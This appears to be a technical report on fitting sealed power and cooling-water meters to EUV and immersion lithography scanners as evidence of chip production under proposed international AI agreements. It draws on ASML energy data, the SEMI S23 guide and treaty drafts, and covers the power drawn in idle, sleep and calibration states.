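# Sealed power and cooling meters as evidence of lithography scanner use

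## Why put a sealed meter on a lithography scanner?

A lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, a thin disc that manufacturers later cut into chips. Advanced processors, including the accelerators that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, go through scanners dozens of times during manufacture. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would cap or halt the production of AI chips, and the parties to such an agreement would want evidence of when each scanner runs. The scanner's software keeps a detailed record, but that software is under the control of the host, the state or company that runs the chip factory (the fab) and whose conduct is in question. Electricity and cooling-water meters could provide independent evidence. An outside inspector would install them, seal them against tampering and read them without relying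 on the host's computers.

### Two kinds of scanner

Chipmakers build a chip up in layers. For each layer they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and the scanner projects the image of a patterned mask onto that film, one small field after another, until it has covered the wafer. Chemical steps then turn the image into a physical structure. One wafer exposed once for one layer counts as one wafer pass, and a finished wafer needs many. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, put a modern 7-nanometre logic chip at more than 80 lithography steps. (The "7-nanometre" label names a generation of manufacturing process, not a dimension on the chip.)

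Shorter wavelengths of light print finer features. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner uses light at 13.5 nanometres. Inside its light source, a carbon-dioxide laser called the drive laser turns 50,000 droplets of tin a second into plasma, which emits the EUV light. Almost every material absorbs light at that wavelength, so the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum, and most of it is lost on the way. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners, which cost between $150 million and $400 million each. An immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanner uses 193-nanometre light from a gas laser, focuses it with lenses and holds a layer of purified water between the last lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML also ships about 90 percent of these scanners. Nikon of Japan makes most of the rest, and China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC),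 has been testing a Chinese-made model.

Advanced chips need both EUV and immersion scanners. Even on the 3-nanometre process of TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, EUV is used for only a handful of layers and immersion machines do most of the printing, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The same article puts ASML's 2025 sales of immersion scanners at 131, and ASML's *Financial performance*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, lists 48 EUV machines for that year.

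A fab without EUV can still make near-frontier chips through multi-patterning. Engineers split one fine pattern into two, three or four coarser ones and expose them in turn on an immersion scanner. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. The method is expensive. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. They also estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Inspectors who metered only EUV machines would therefore miss all of China's multi-patterned production. The extra scanner hours do help inspectors, because each chip takes more energy to make and a meter has more to register.

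Scanners are also fast, so a meter would have to catch even short periods of undeclared use. ASML's *Strategic report* gives 230 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E, its latest widely sold EUV model. A common immersion model exposes 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower rate, it would complete about 2.4 million passes a year if it never stopped, and about 13,000 in one undeclared weekend. If a finished wafer needed 100 immersion passes, that weekend would provide enough for about 130 finished wafers.

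Export controls have affected where these machines are installed. The Netherlands has barred EUV exports to China since 2019, and it introduced licence requirements for advanced immersion models in steps up to September 2024. Chinese buyers stocked up in the meantime, taking 70 percent of ASML's immersion sales in 2024, and China now has several hundred DUV machines. China's share of ASML's total unit sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in Chinese fabs. Lawmakers hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill in December, over the objections of the Dutch trade minister, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*. The measure may now have to wait until the new year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law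 affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

These rules govern who may buy and maintain a scanner, but they provide no information about how heavily an installed one is used. A servicing ban could even remove a source of that information, because immersion scanners need specialised maintenance roughly every six months and ASML's engineers often do it on site.

### The machine's own records

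A scanner's control software keeps a detailed log of the machine's work. For each wafer, it typically records the time, the lot and wafer number, the mask, the exposure recipe, the dose of light, and the focus and alignment measurements that engineers use to trace defects. It also logs faults and maintenance, and sends much of this data to the fab's factory-control system. An inspector with an accurate copy of the log would need little else, because it would show the number of wafer passes each hour, and the mask identities would help identify which chips the fab was making.

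But the host holds the copies. Its staff have administrator access to the factory-control system, physical access to the scanner's computers and plenty of time between inspections. They could delete a night's entries, set back a clock, record production wafers as test exposures, or run the machine on modified software that logs nothing.

There is some evidence that hosts have the skill to forge a scanner's logs. Chinese fabs have upgraded immersion scanners after delivery to make chips beyond the machines' original purpose, and in December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted licences for software that could "jailbreak" DUV machines into configurations useful for multi-patterning. Forging logs is a different task, but an inspector could hardly assume that engineers who can reconfigure a scanner would fail at it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett,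 Scher and Abecassis (2025) similarly warn that software monitoring of AI chips may be easier to subvert than other methods, and they give it their lowest rating for technological readiness.

Forging a scanner's logs would still take considerable work. The dose, focus and alignment data for thousands of wafers would have to look as if they came from a real machine that drifts and corrects itself, and they would have to match the fab's mask inventory, chemical purchases and chip output. ASML could in principle have each scanner sign its logs cryptographically, but this would not help with scanners built by the host's own suppliers. The logs are therefore useful as claims for an inspector to check against other evidence.

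### Measuring from outside

A physical check can work without relying on the scanner's software. To expose a wafer, a scanner needs electricity to power its laser and to move the wafer and the mask back and forth at high acceleration. Nearly all of this energy turns into heat, and the process cooling water carries much of it out of the machine. The host cannot let the heat build up, because the scanner is sensitive to temperature. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, says in ASML's annual report that at nanometre accuracy a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree may have huge implications.

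An inspector can fit meters where the power cables enter a scanner and where the cooling pipes carry its heat out. An EUV scanner draws on the order of a megawatt, and an immersion scanner draws much less. The readings don't reveal the chip design, the mask or the recipe, all of which chipmakers guard closely. They do show how busy the fab is, and some companies would object to revealing that too.

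Sealed meters also keep recording between inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates physical inspection of data centres and fabs as deployable now, but labour-intensive and incapable of continuous monitoring.

A scanner needs energy to make exposures, so a low meter reading can rule out production. A high reading does not prove production, because a scanner that is exposing nothing still draws power around the clock to run its pumps, hold its temperature and carry out tests.

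### Three questions for an inspector

Parties to an agreement might want to know whether a machine the host has declared idle is really off, whether a working machine stayed under an agreed cap on use, or whether the host's exposure records match the machine's energy use. A meter would have to meet very different requirements to answer each of these questions.

The meter's easiest use is checking a declared shutdown. If the host has disconnected the scanner, the meter should read close to zero for weeks, and the host would need to explain any sustained load. A fairly crude instrument would do, and the inspector's main worry would be a supply line that bypasses it. Checking is harder if the host wants to keep the scanner warm for a quick restart. The inspector then has to distinguish the scanner's baseline load, the power it draws while exposing no wafers, from its load while exposing them.

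An inspector checking a cap on use must convert energy into wafer passes. Let *E* be the energy that the meter records over a period, *P* the lowest power at which the machine can expose wafers, and *r* its maximum throughput in wafers per hour. The machine cannot have exposed wafers for longer than *E*/*P* hours, so it cannot have made more than *rE*/*P* passes. This limit holds whatever the machine did the rest of the time, but it is loose because it treats all the energy as used during exposure. If the inspector knows the baseline load *B* and that the machine never dropped below it, they can tighten the limit on exposure time to (*E* − *BT*)/(*P* − *B*), where *T* is the length of the period in hours.

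Suppose the baseline load is half the exposing power, and the meter shows three quarters of the energy that nonstop exposure would have used. The loose limit then allows exposure for 75 percent of the period, while the tighter estimate gives 50 percent. A host that secretly switched off parts of the machine between batches could expose for more than the estimated 50 percent of the period, up to the 75 percent limit.

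*P* and *r* also change over time. ASML reports that the energy an EUV machine uses per wafer pass has fallen by 57 percent since 2018, and it aims for a further 30 to 40 percent over the next five to ten years. The NXE:3800E processes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous EUV model. ASML also carried out a significant number of upgrades on machines in customers' fabs during 2025, so the figures can change for a scanner that is already installed, and an inspector using the old ones would undercount wafer passes.

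The most demanding use of a meter is checking the host's exposure log against the scanner's energy use. The host hands over the log, and the inspector calculates what the scanner should have drawn each hour if the log were true, then compares that with the meter readings. If the log shows a quiet night but the meter recorded a full exposing load, the host has to explain the contradiction. To cheat, the host would have to falsify the log and also make the physical load match it.

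Even a perfect match cannot show which kind of chip a scanner printed, because the same scanner uses similar amounts of energy to print AI accelerators and phone processors. Parties that wanted to cap AI chips in particular, rather than wafer passes in general, would need other evidence to distinguish them.

### What treaty proposals contain

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California that favours a halt to the most dangerous AI development, has produced much of the work on this subject. Barnett and colleagues, who work there, list the shutdown of particular fabs as a measure "verifiable via satellite imagery, electricity monitoring, etc." They rate it as highly ready, meaning that they see no technological hurdle. They give only a medium rating to inspecting a working fab, for example to check that it makes no more than a set number of chips. They don't describe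 the electricity monitoring further, but a meter on a whole fab would combine the scanners' load with that of hundreds of other tools and the cleanroom's air handling. It would therefore be suitable for checking that a fab has shut down, but would reveal little about a single scanner in a fab that still makes other chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat fab monitoring as one way to establish where AI chips are from the outset, and they recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes for checking claims about chip production. They assume that the violator is a well-resourced state, which is also the right assumption for a scanner meter. They doubt that power readings could classify what AI chips are computing if such a state were trying to hide it. A scanner meter would only need to show whether the scanner is exposing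 wafers, which is a much coarser distinction, but the same state would try to hide that too.

The fullest treaty text is the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its Article VI would place AI chip production under monitoring from fabrication onwards, and several of its provisions call for just the kind of evidence that a scanner meter might supply:

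- Production halts at any facility where tracking is not feasible, and a technical body oversees the decommissioning or repurposing of monitored fabs. Both require proof that machines are off or doing something else.
- The agreement's executive council may limit total annual production of AI chips, which calls for a measure of output.
- Transfers of chipmaking equipment between parties need the council's consensus, so inspectors would know where the scanners are.

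The drafters name EUV machines as a key input worth monitoring but leave the monitoring methods to a future annex. They also suggest that inspectors could tell AI chips from others by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, but inspectors would have to look for those features in the finished product or its design. The drafters cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as precedent. Under that treaty, inspectors watched the perimeter of former missile plants and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles that left. This let them check an activity without entering the place where it happened, as a meter on a cable would.

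Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals. Three include fab inspections and two include caps on chip production. Five include power monitoring, which they list as a method for finding hidden facilities rather than checking declared ones. They argue that tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips would strengthen controls on fabs, especially if violations come to require less computing and small covert fabs become worthwhile. Such tracking covers a machine's location, so it would not show whether a scanner had been running.

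There appears to be no published proposal to put a meter on an individual scanner. The closest proposal is in the next article of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which lists power and heat measurements among the ways to verify the use of AI chips in declared data centres. Nobody seems to have worked out an equivalent for the scanners that print those chips, or tested one in a fab.

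## How much power does a scanner draw, and where does it go?

ASML measures the power use of each scanner model and publishes the results in its annual report. The NXE:3800E uses 1.26 megawatts (MW), and the immersion scanners use about 0.16 MW. These figures are for equivalent power, which is the electricity a scanner draws plus the energy the rest of the fab uses to supply it with cooling water and gases. A meter on the scanner's power cables would show a lower figure, but ASML does not appear to publish how much lower.

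### ASML's figures by model

ASML's 2025 annual report gives these results for EUV and immersion scanners:

| Model | Type | Year measured | Equivalent power (MW) | Wafers per hour | Energy per wafer pass (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | EUV | 2018 | 1.44 | 112 | 12.8 |
| NXE:3400C | EUV | 2020 | 1.31 | 136 | 9.6 |
| NXE:3600D | EUV | 2021 | 1.32 | 160 | 8.3 |
| NXE:3600D | EUV | 2023 | 1.23 | 160 | 7.7 |
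| NXE:3800E | EUV | 2024 | 1.31 | 220 | 5.9 |
| NXE:3800E | EUV | 2025 | 1.26 | 230 | 5.5 |
| EXE:5000A | High-NA EUV | 2025 | 1.37 | 53 | 25.8 |
| NXT:1980Di | Immersion | 2015 | 0.16 | 275 | 0.59 |
| NXT:2050i | Immersion | 2020 | 0.16 | 295 | 0.54 |
| NXT:1960Bi (upgraded) | Immersion | 2021 | 0.15 | 250 | 0.60 |
| NXT:2100i | Immersion | 2022 | 0.16 | 295 | 0.55 |
| NXT:1980Fi | Immersion | 2023 | 0.17 | 330 | 0.52 |
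| NXT:2150 | Immersion | 2024 | 0.17 | 310 | 0.55 |

The last column is power divided by throughput in ASML's acceptance test. The EXE:5000A is from the newer High NA generation, whose wider optics print finer features. Its energy per pass looks very high because the test machine could not yet run at its full 110 wafers an hour. At that speed and the same power, it would use about 12.5 kWh per pass.

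EUV machines have become more efficient mainly by getting faster. Between the NXE:3400B and the NXE:3800E, power fell by 13 percent while throughput doubled. ASML had aimed for 5.1 kWh per pass by 2025, according to its *Reporting on sustainable long-term value creation*.

An EUV pass takes about ten times as much energy as an immersion pass. If a fab replaces one EUV pass with four immersion passes, its scanners use about 2.2 kWh instead of 5.5 kWh. Multi-patterning therefore uses less scanner energy than EUV, even though it takes more scanner hours. Running 13,000 undeclared immersion passes over a weekend would use only about 7.7 MWh, which is what an NXE:3800E uses in six hours.

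Even for a single model, the published power is only a rough guide. ASML measured the NXE:3600D twice, two years apart, and the second result was 90 kilowatts (kW) lower at the same throughput, a difference of more than half the load of an immersion scanner. Energy per pass also depends on the dose, the amount of light that the film on the wafer needs, because a layer that needs more light takes longer to expose. ASML tests its EUV machines at 30 or 50 millijoules per square centimetre.

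### What equivalent power includes

The method comes from a guide called S23, published by SEMI, the trade association for chipmaking equipment and materials. S23 is meant to help chipmakers compare the energy use of different tools, and those tools consume much more than electricity. A tester measures the electrical power and the flow of each utility, such as cooling water, nitrogen or compressed air. Each flow is then multiplied by an energy conversion factor, and the results are added up:

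*P*(equivalent) = *P*(electrical) + *f*₁*q*₁ + *f*₂*q*₂ + …

Here each *q* is a flow in cubic metres per hour, and each *f* is the energy needed to supply one cubic metre. For example, a gas with a factor of 0.25 kWh per cubic metre would add 25 kW to the total for a tool that uses 100 cubic metres an hour. No meter on the tool would register that power, because the fab or its gas supplier uses it elsewhere.

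The factor for cooling water similarly represents the energy needed to pump and chill the water, which depends on the fab. Nguyen's *Revision to SEMI S23 Approved* describes a 2021 revision, made with the participation of ASML and Nikon, that treats water cooled in outdoor towers separately. Towers use far less energy than refrigeration, but in warm climates they cannot supply cold enough water year-round. The same scanner can therefore have a different equivalent power in Taiwan and in Ireland while drawing the same electricity. ASML estimates that running an EUV machine on warmer cooling water could save about 100 kW, or 8 percent of its equivalent power. Much of that saving would presumably come from the fab's chillers, so a meter on the scanner would not show it.

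Jones (2022) explains in *SEMI's S23 Standard* that the suggested factors are meant to be broadly representative, and that equipment makers may use their own if they document the reasons. Fabs can also calculate their own factors. *Assessment of the SEMI energy conversion factor and its application* (2017) presents a calculator for this and applies it to three high-tech fabs. Because S23 is a guide, it leaves suppliers some discretion. In SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2023), a task force proposed turning it into a formal test method to create "a more level playing field". Inspectors should therefore be careful when comparing ASML's figures with another manufacturer's.

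The best available evidence on how much of the total an electricity meter would record covers chipmaking tools in general. Ma's *Discussion on Energy-Saving Design of Semiconductor Equipment Based on SEMI S23* draws on 150 field measurement reports and puts electricity at 60 to 90 percent of a tool's equivalent energy. Cooling water accounts for 5 to 40 percent, and the air conditioning needed to remove heat from the room for 2 to 20 percent. If scanners fall within the range for electricity, an NXE:3800E draws between 0.76 and 1.13 MW at its terminals, and a typical immersion scanner between 0.10 and 0.14 MW. These ranges are too wide for setting a cap on production, so an inspector would have to measure the actual machine while it exposed a known number of wafers.

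It is also unclear which operating states the 1.26 MW figure covers. ASML measures its scanners in full production, idle and asleep, but doesn't explain how it combines the results into a single figure. The figure appears to include some time when the machine isn't exposing wafers. ASML credits its recent energy savings mainly to a sleep mode that cuts the laser's power when the machine needs no light, and this could not lower a figure measured only during exposure. The power during exposure may therefore be closer to the 1.31 MW that ASML reported for the same model a year earlier.

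Waiting time causes a larger error in the energy per pass. According to Jones, S23 assumes a standard year in which a tool spends 70 percent of its time processing wafers, 25 percent waiting and 5 percent out of service. If an NXE:3800E drew 1.26 MW throughout its waiting time, it would average about 7.5 kWh per pass over the year. An inspector who divided its annual energy by the published 5.5 kWh would overestimate the number of passes by more than a third.

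Third-party estimates leave a scanner's actual power draw uncertain. TechSpot's *EUV chip production will soon reach record levels of energy consumption* reports figures from the consultancy TechInsights of up to 1,170 kW for current EUV machines and around 1,400 kW for High NA. *Shining brighter* (Van Gerven, 2025) gives the same consultancy's annual figures as 10.2 and 12.2 gigawatt-hours. These match almost exactly what the machines would use running at the stated power all year, so they are upper limits, not measured consumption. Both power estimates are within about 7 percent of ASML's equivalent figures, but TechInsights may have started from ASML's data, in which case the agreement is weak evidence of the load at the terminals.

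### Inside an EUV machine

The light source takes the largest share of an EUV system's energy, according to ASML. *EUV lithography* (Banine, 2013), written as ASML was preparing its first production machines, describes how the source works. A seed laser produces a train of weak pulses, with a design power of 350 watts. A chain of amplifiers filled with carbon dioxide gas raises this to tens of kilowatts, and a beam line carries the pulses up to a vessel beside the scanner. There, a first pulse spreads each tin droplet into a wider target, and a second, much stronger pulse turns it into plasma.

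Most of the energy is lost at every stage. Banine's plan called for 47 kW of laser light to deliver 250 watts of usable EUV. Only 3.3 percent of the laser's energy became EUV light, and much of that never reached the scanner. The mirrors then absorb most of what remains. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, counts ten mirrors between the source and the wafer. If each reflects 65 percent of the light, only 1.3 percent gets through, so 250 watts from the source would put about 3 watts on the wafer. Shintake estimates that making the light takes about 1 MW of electricity.

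ASML does not publish a full breakdown of the 1.26 MW, but it reports that switching off the drive laser for short intervals immediately saves about 400 kW, nearly a third of the total. The laser's full share is larger because turbines keep circulating its gas during these pauses. ASML plans a separate sleep mode for the turbines.

The other figure is for hydrogen, which flows through the machine at low pressure to protect the mirrors. The fab has to supply the gas, pump it out and treat the exhaust. ASML puts hydrogen management at more than 20 percent of an EUV system's energy use, or at least 250 kW for an NXE:3800E. Some of that energy is probably used outside the scanner to make and treat the gas. ASML and its suppliers are introducing equipment that should recover 80 percent of the hydrogen and halve the associated power. Installing it could cut a scanner's equivalent power by about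 125 kW without changing the number of wafers it exposes.

Shintake's 1 MW and ASML's 250 kW for hydrogen add up to 1.25 MW, which leaves almost none of the 1.26 MW total for the rest of the machine. Shintake's round figure must be too high or include some of the power for hydrogen and cooling.

The remaining loads are the vacuum pumps, the stages that carry the mask and wafer, and the electronics. *Considerations for cost of ownership in EUV lithography* (Keen, Bailey and colleagues, 2011) points out that EUV needs a vacuum system, which earlier lithography did not. It attributes about 30 percent of a typical fab's energy use to vacuum equipment, but that figure covers all the fab's tools. There seem to be no public power figures for the pumps, stages or electronics of a particular scanner.

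A different design could draw far less power. Shintake proposes a projector with only two mirrors and a simpler light path, which would cut the electricity needed to make EUV light from about 1 MW to 80 kW. Van Gerven reports on a US project investigating a new type of drive laser that could make the source ten times as efficient. Chipmakers can't yet buy either, but an inspector should not assume that an EUV scanner from a builder other than ASML would need a megawatt.

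### Inside an immersion machine

An immersion scanner uses an excimer laser, which produces pulses by sending electrical discharges through a mixture of gases. This laser can be far smaller than the one in an EUV scanner because lenses absorb a much smaller share of the light than EUV mirrors do. The scanner also uses power to move its stages quickly, hold the lens at a constant temperature, and purify, supply and remove the water under the lens.

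ASML gives no breakdown for these parts either, but its figures for "dry" DUV scanners, which use no immersion water, allow a rough estimate. The XT:1460, a dry 193-nanometre scanner on an older, slower platform, uses 0.07 MW in total, so its laser must use less than that. The NXT:1470 has the same wavelength but uses the same faster platform as the immersion models in the table, and it draws 0.13 MW. The faster platform, with its stages, motors and electronics, therefore seems to add about 60 kW. Immersion, along with any increase in laser power, adds another 20 to 40 kW.

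These estimates are approximate because ASML rounds to the nearest 10 kW and the machines run at different speeds. The NXT:870B, another dry model, also suggests that speed strongly affects power draw. It has no immersion system, but it exposes 401 wafers an hour and draws 0.17 MW, as much as the immersion scanners with the highest power draw. The laser probably accounts for less than half of an immersion scanner's load, so a meter on the laser alone would miss most of the energy.

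### Which feeds a meter would have to cover

Much of a scanner's equipment stands outside the cleanroom. Banine's cross-section of an EUV system shows the source vessel and scanner on the fab floor, with the laser's seed unit and amplifiers on the sub-fab floor below. An inspector's checklist could start with the equipment ASML includes in its own measurements. For EUV machines, this is the source, scanner, laser, exhaust treatment, "relevant cabinets" and an item labelled PVAC, presumably the vacuum pumping. For immersion machines, it is the scanner, the laser and all gas and water supplies.

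| Equipment | Usual location | Evidence of its load |
|---|---|---|
| **EUV:** scanner body (stages, controls, electronics) | Cleanroom | No published figure |
| **EUV:** source vessel and droplet generator | Cleanroom | No published figure |
| **EUV:** drive laser (seed unit, amplifiers, gas turbines, power supplies) | Sub-fab | More than 400 kW |
| **EUV:** vacuum pumps | Sub-fab | No published figure |
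| **EUV:** hydrogen supply and exhaust treatment | Sub-fab and gas plant | More than 250 kW, partly away from the scanner |
| **Immersion:** scanner body | Cleanroom | Probably more than half of the total |
| **Immersion:** excimer laser | Beside the scanner or in the sub-fab | Probably less than 70 kW |
| **Immersion:** water and temperature control cabinets | Beside the scanner or in the sub-fab | Part of the 20 to 40 kW that immersion adds |
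| **Both:** cooling-water plant | Central utility building | Varies with the fab and the water temperature |

A meter on only the body of an EUV scanner would miss the pumps, as well as the drive laser and hydrogen equipment, which together draw at least 650 kW. Its readings would show that the stages were moving and the electronics were on, but not whether the scanner was producing light. That is enough to verify a shutdown, provided the body has no other power supply, because a scanner cannot expose wafers without its stages. It is too little to verify a cap on use or check the exposure log. The drive laser is the most important feed to meter for those purposes, because it is the largest known load and the scanner cannot produce EUV light without it.

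The pumps and exhaust treatment are harder to assign to one machine. They are separate equipment, and SEMI has a standard for the signals a process tool sends to make them save energy when the tool has no wafers to process. Some fabs may connect several tools to one exhaust unit, and the cooling-water plant serves the whole site. An inspector could leave out this shared equipment and still have a useful record, as long as the reference measurements for the scanner also left it out.

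ASML does not appear to publish the number or voltage of a scanner's electrical feeds. Customers presumably receive these details with the installation instructions. The arrangement may differ between fabs, since Jones notes that S23 recommends using the highest supply voltage available. At 400 volts, a common level for three-phase industrial supplies, a load of 1 MW requires more than 1,400 amps, so an EUV system very likely has several feeds. An immersion scanner drawing 0.14 MW would need about 200 amps and could run on a single feed, or on separate feeds for the scanner and the laser. Before sealing any meters, the inspector would have to trace each cable from the distribution board to the equipment.

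Moving the meter upstream to a switchboard that supplies the whole lithography area would make missing a feed less likely, but it would also make each scanner harder to distinguish. TechInsights' *Breaking Down the Environment 'Budgets' of Chipmaking* (2025) estimates that a cluster of EUV scanners and its supporting systems can draw tens of megawatts. At that load, one EUV scanner would account for a few percent of the reading, and one immersion scanner for less than 1 percent.

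## What does the load look like when no chips are being made?

A scanner that is making no chips can draw almost as much power as one in full production, or none at all, depending on which parts its operators leave running. The best evidence is the figures ASML and TSMC have published for energy-saving modes on EUV machines. There seem to be no published measurements for most other non-producing states, or for immersion scanners in any non-producing state.

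### The non-producing states

Edwards' *Save Energy Save Money Save the Planet* defines the four operating modes in S23, the SEMI guide that ASML uses to measure its machines. In process mode, a tool is working on wafers. In idle mode, it uses less energy but can resume work within 15 seconds. In rest mode, which it enters automatically, it uses even less. It enters sleep mode on an outside command and needs some time to return to idle. A tool may have several sleep levels, each with a different load.

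SEMI lists only these four modes in its description of the guide, so a supplier can apparently follow S23 without measuring a machine under repair or in long-term storage. Fabs track such periods using another SEMI standard, E10, which divides a machine's hours into categories such as standby, engineering work and downtime but doesn't cover energy.

ASML's "sleep" mode includes drive laser pauses short enough to fit into normal operation, so it sounds closer to what S23 calls rest mode. An agreement would be clearer if it defined each state by which parts of the machine are off. The table does this for six states, roughly in order of falling power.

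| State | What is running | EUV load | Immersion load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating | Everything, at least some of the time | No published figure; can reach the exposing load | No published figure; can reach the exposing load |
| Ready and waiting | Everything except the moving stages, and sometimes the laser | No published figure; probably close to the exposing load if the laser stays on | No published figure |
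| Sleep mode | Everything except the laser's power supply | About 400 kW below the same machine with its laser on | No published figure |
| Maintenance | Whatever the engineers have not isolated | No published figure; changes from hour to hour | No published figure; changes from hour to hour |
| Long-term shutdown, kept warm | Temperature control, clean gas, some electronics and, for EUV, vacuum pumps | No published figure | No published figure |
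| Fully off | Nothing | Zero | Zero |

### Ready and waiting

Scanners often wait for the next batch of wafers, for a mask, or for another tool to recover from a fault. The standard year in S23 allows 2,190 hours for this. The scanner needs no light while it waits, so one might expect its load to fall sharply.

An EUV scanner without a sleep mode probably still draws hundreds of kilowatts when it is making no chips. ASML's saving of 400 kW comes from switching the drive laser off when the machine needs no EUV light, so the laser must have been drawing at least that much at those times before ASML introduced the feature. An older patent by Fomenkov, Brown and colleagues, *EUV Light Source with Subsystem(s) for Maintaining LPP Drive Laser Output*, proposed keeping the laser's output up while the source emits no EUV. The likely reason is stability, since a powerful laser and its optics would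 drift if they cooled down in every pause. The patent alone doesn't show that any machine in a fab worked this way, but ASML's figure suggests that many did.

Other kinds of chipmaking tools have had the same problem. Semiconductor Digest's *Strategies for energy reduction in semiconductor manufacturing* (2008) describes studies by SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers. In data from 2000, some tools used about as much energy when idle as when processing wafers. Those tools are a poor guide to scanners, because heating and vacuum pumps took 70 to 90 percent of the power in the equipment SEMATECH studied, and both run whether or not a wafer is present. The data also predate low-power idle modes for pumps and other support equipment. But Ma found in 2025 that many chipmaking tools still had no sleep mode and waited in a high-energy standby state.

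Coordination was part of the problem because fabs had no good way to tell when a tool and its support equipment had stopped processing, according to SEMI, and the industry had no agreed standby states from which a tool could return smoothly to work. SEMI's volunteers have since written standards for both.

An immersion scanner should show a larger drop while it waits, because an excimer laser uses most of its energy to make pulses and can stop making them. The size of the drop is unknown. The laser probably draws less than 70 kW of the machine's roughly 160 kW, so stopping it would cut the load by less than about 44 percent. Halting the stages would reduce the load somewhat more. The electronics, water system and temperature control would keep running. Some lasers may also keep firing behind a closed shutter to stay stable, which would make the drop smaller.

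SEMI, SEMATECH and the laser makers do not appear to have published measurements of the idle load of an immersion scanner or its laser. An inspector with a meter in place could quickly get this data by asking the host to hold the scanner ready for an hour without exposing anything, then run it at full speed for another hour.

### Sleep modes

ASML released its first sleep mode for EUV machines in 2024. It switches off the radio-frequency supply that energises the carbon dioxide gas in the drive laser, and customers' tests have confirmed that this saves about 400 kW. ASML also plans a sleep mode for the laser's gas turbines but has not said how much more power that would save.

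TSMC has linked energy saving on its EUV machines to its fab automation system, which manages the flow of wafers. It began introducing its EUV Dynamic Energy Saving Program at three fabs in September 2025 and planned to cover all its EUV machines worldwide by the end of that year. TSMC says the programme lowers a machine's instantaneous power by 44 percent. The company estimates from a pilot in one fab that the programme saves 8 percent of a machine's annual energy use without reducing production capacity.

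These two percentages give a rough idea of how much time the machines spend in the energy-saving state. Let *f* be the fraction of the year they spend in it. If both percentages refer to the same normal power, then

*f* × 44% = 8%, so *f* = 8/44, or about 18%.

That is about 1,600 hours a year. TSMC has not published such a figure, and this estimate is probably too high for its machines as a group, because TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives the annual saving as "up to" 8 percent. The report also describes the 44 percent as a cut in "peak" power. This is hard to take literally, because the laser must still run at full power to expose wafers, and a lower peak would have saved far more than 8 percent over the year.

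TSMC's long-term projection also suggests a lower average saving. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reduces peak power consumption of EUV tools by 44%* (2025) notes that the company has not disclosed how the programme works, but it very likely pauses the drive laser. If so, the 44 percent reduction is about 400 kW, and the machine draws roughly 910 kW with the laser on and 510 kW with it off. An 8 percent saving would then be about 640 megawatt-hours (MWh) per machine each year. TSMC expects to save 190,000 MWh in total by 2030, which 60 machines would save in five years at that rate. It probably has more than 60, given that ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025 alone. With 120 machines, the average saving would be 4 percent, and the machines would spend about 9 percent of their time in the energy-saving state.

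The 910 kW figure is also a rough estimate of what an electricity meter on an EUV machine would read, and it is near the middle of the 760 to 1,130 kW range estimated from other chipmaking tools. The estimate is weak because TSMC runs several models and may have measured its 44 percent differently from ASML.

Sleep mode helps an inspector mainly by creating a large difference in load between exposing wafers and idling. On an EUV machine that sleeps whenever it has no wafers to expose, the meter would show a drop of about 400 kW each time. But the host controls the setting. If the host switches sleep mode off, the drive laser draws nearly full power whether or not the machine is exposing wafers, and the host can hide undeclared production in hours when the machine appears to be waiting. The host would not need a separate decoy load (equipment run only to produce an expected meter reading),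 because the scanner's own laser would serve as one.

An agreement could close this gap by requiring the host to keep sleep mode on. A long period at full load with no exposures in the log would then break the rules or need an explanation. The requirement would be a small burden on the host, since sleep mode saves electricity and TSMC reports no loss of output. But it would work only on machines that have sleep mode, and a host cut off from ASML's servicing might not be able to install it.

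Immersion scanners are behind EUV machines in this respect. TSMC is evaluating a similar function for DUV equipment, and ASML planned to release its first energy-efficiency upgrade for immersion systems in 2026. Neither company has published the expected saving.

### Calibration and test exposures

A scanner must align each layer with the last to within a few nanometres. Its optics and stages drift as temperatures change and parts wear, so the fab has to calibrate it regularly. Calibration involves several kinds of work, which affect the load differently.

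Some calibration takes place during production. Nikon, for example, lists a function that automatically refocuses the scanner's alignment sensor for each lot, the batch of wafers that moves through the fab together. Adjustments like this add no separate period of load for an inspector to account for.

Engineers also expose test patterns on a few wafers, measure the results on another instrument and feed corrections back to the scanner. Fabs don't appear to publish how often they do this or how long it takes. At its rated speed, an NXE:3800E could expose ten test wafers in under three minutes, using about 55 kWh. The measurements may take much longer, but the scanner can sit idle or return to production in the meantime.

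Engineers can tune a scanner's light source without a wafer. After replacing the tin droplet generator or part of the drive laser, they have to fire the laser at the droplets and adjust its aim and timing until the light output is steady. The laser may draw full power throughout. Engineers also test an excimer laser after changing its gas, and can do so with the shutter closed.

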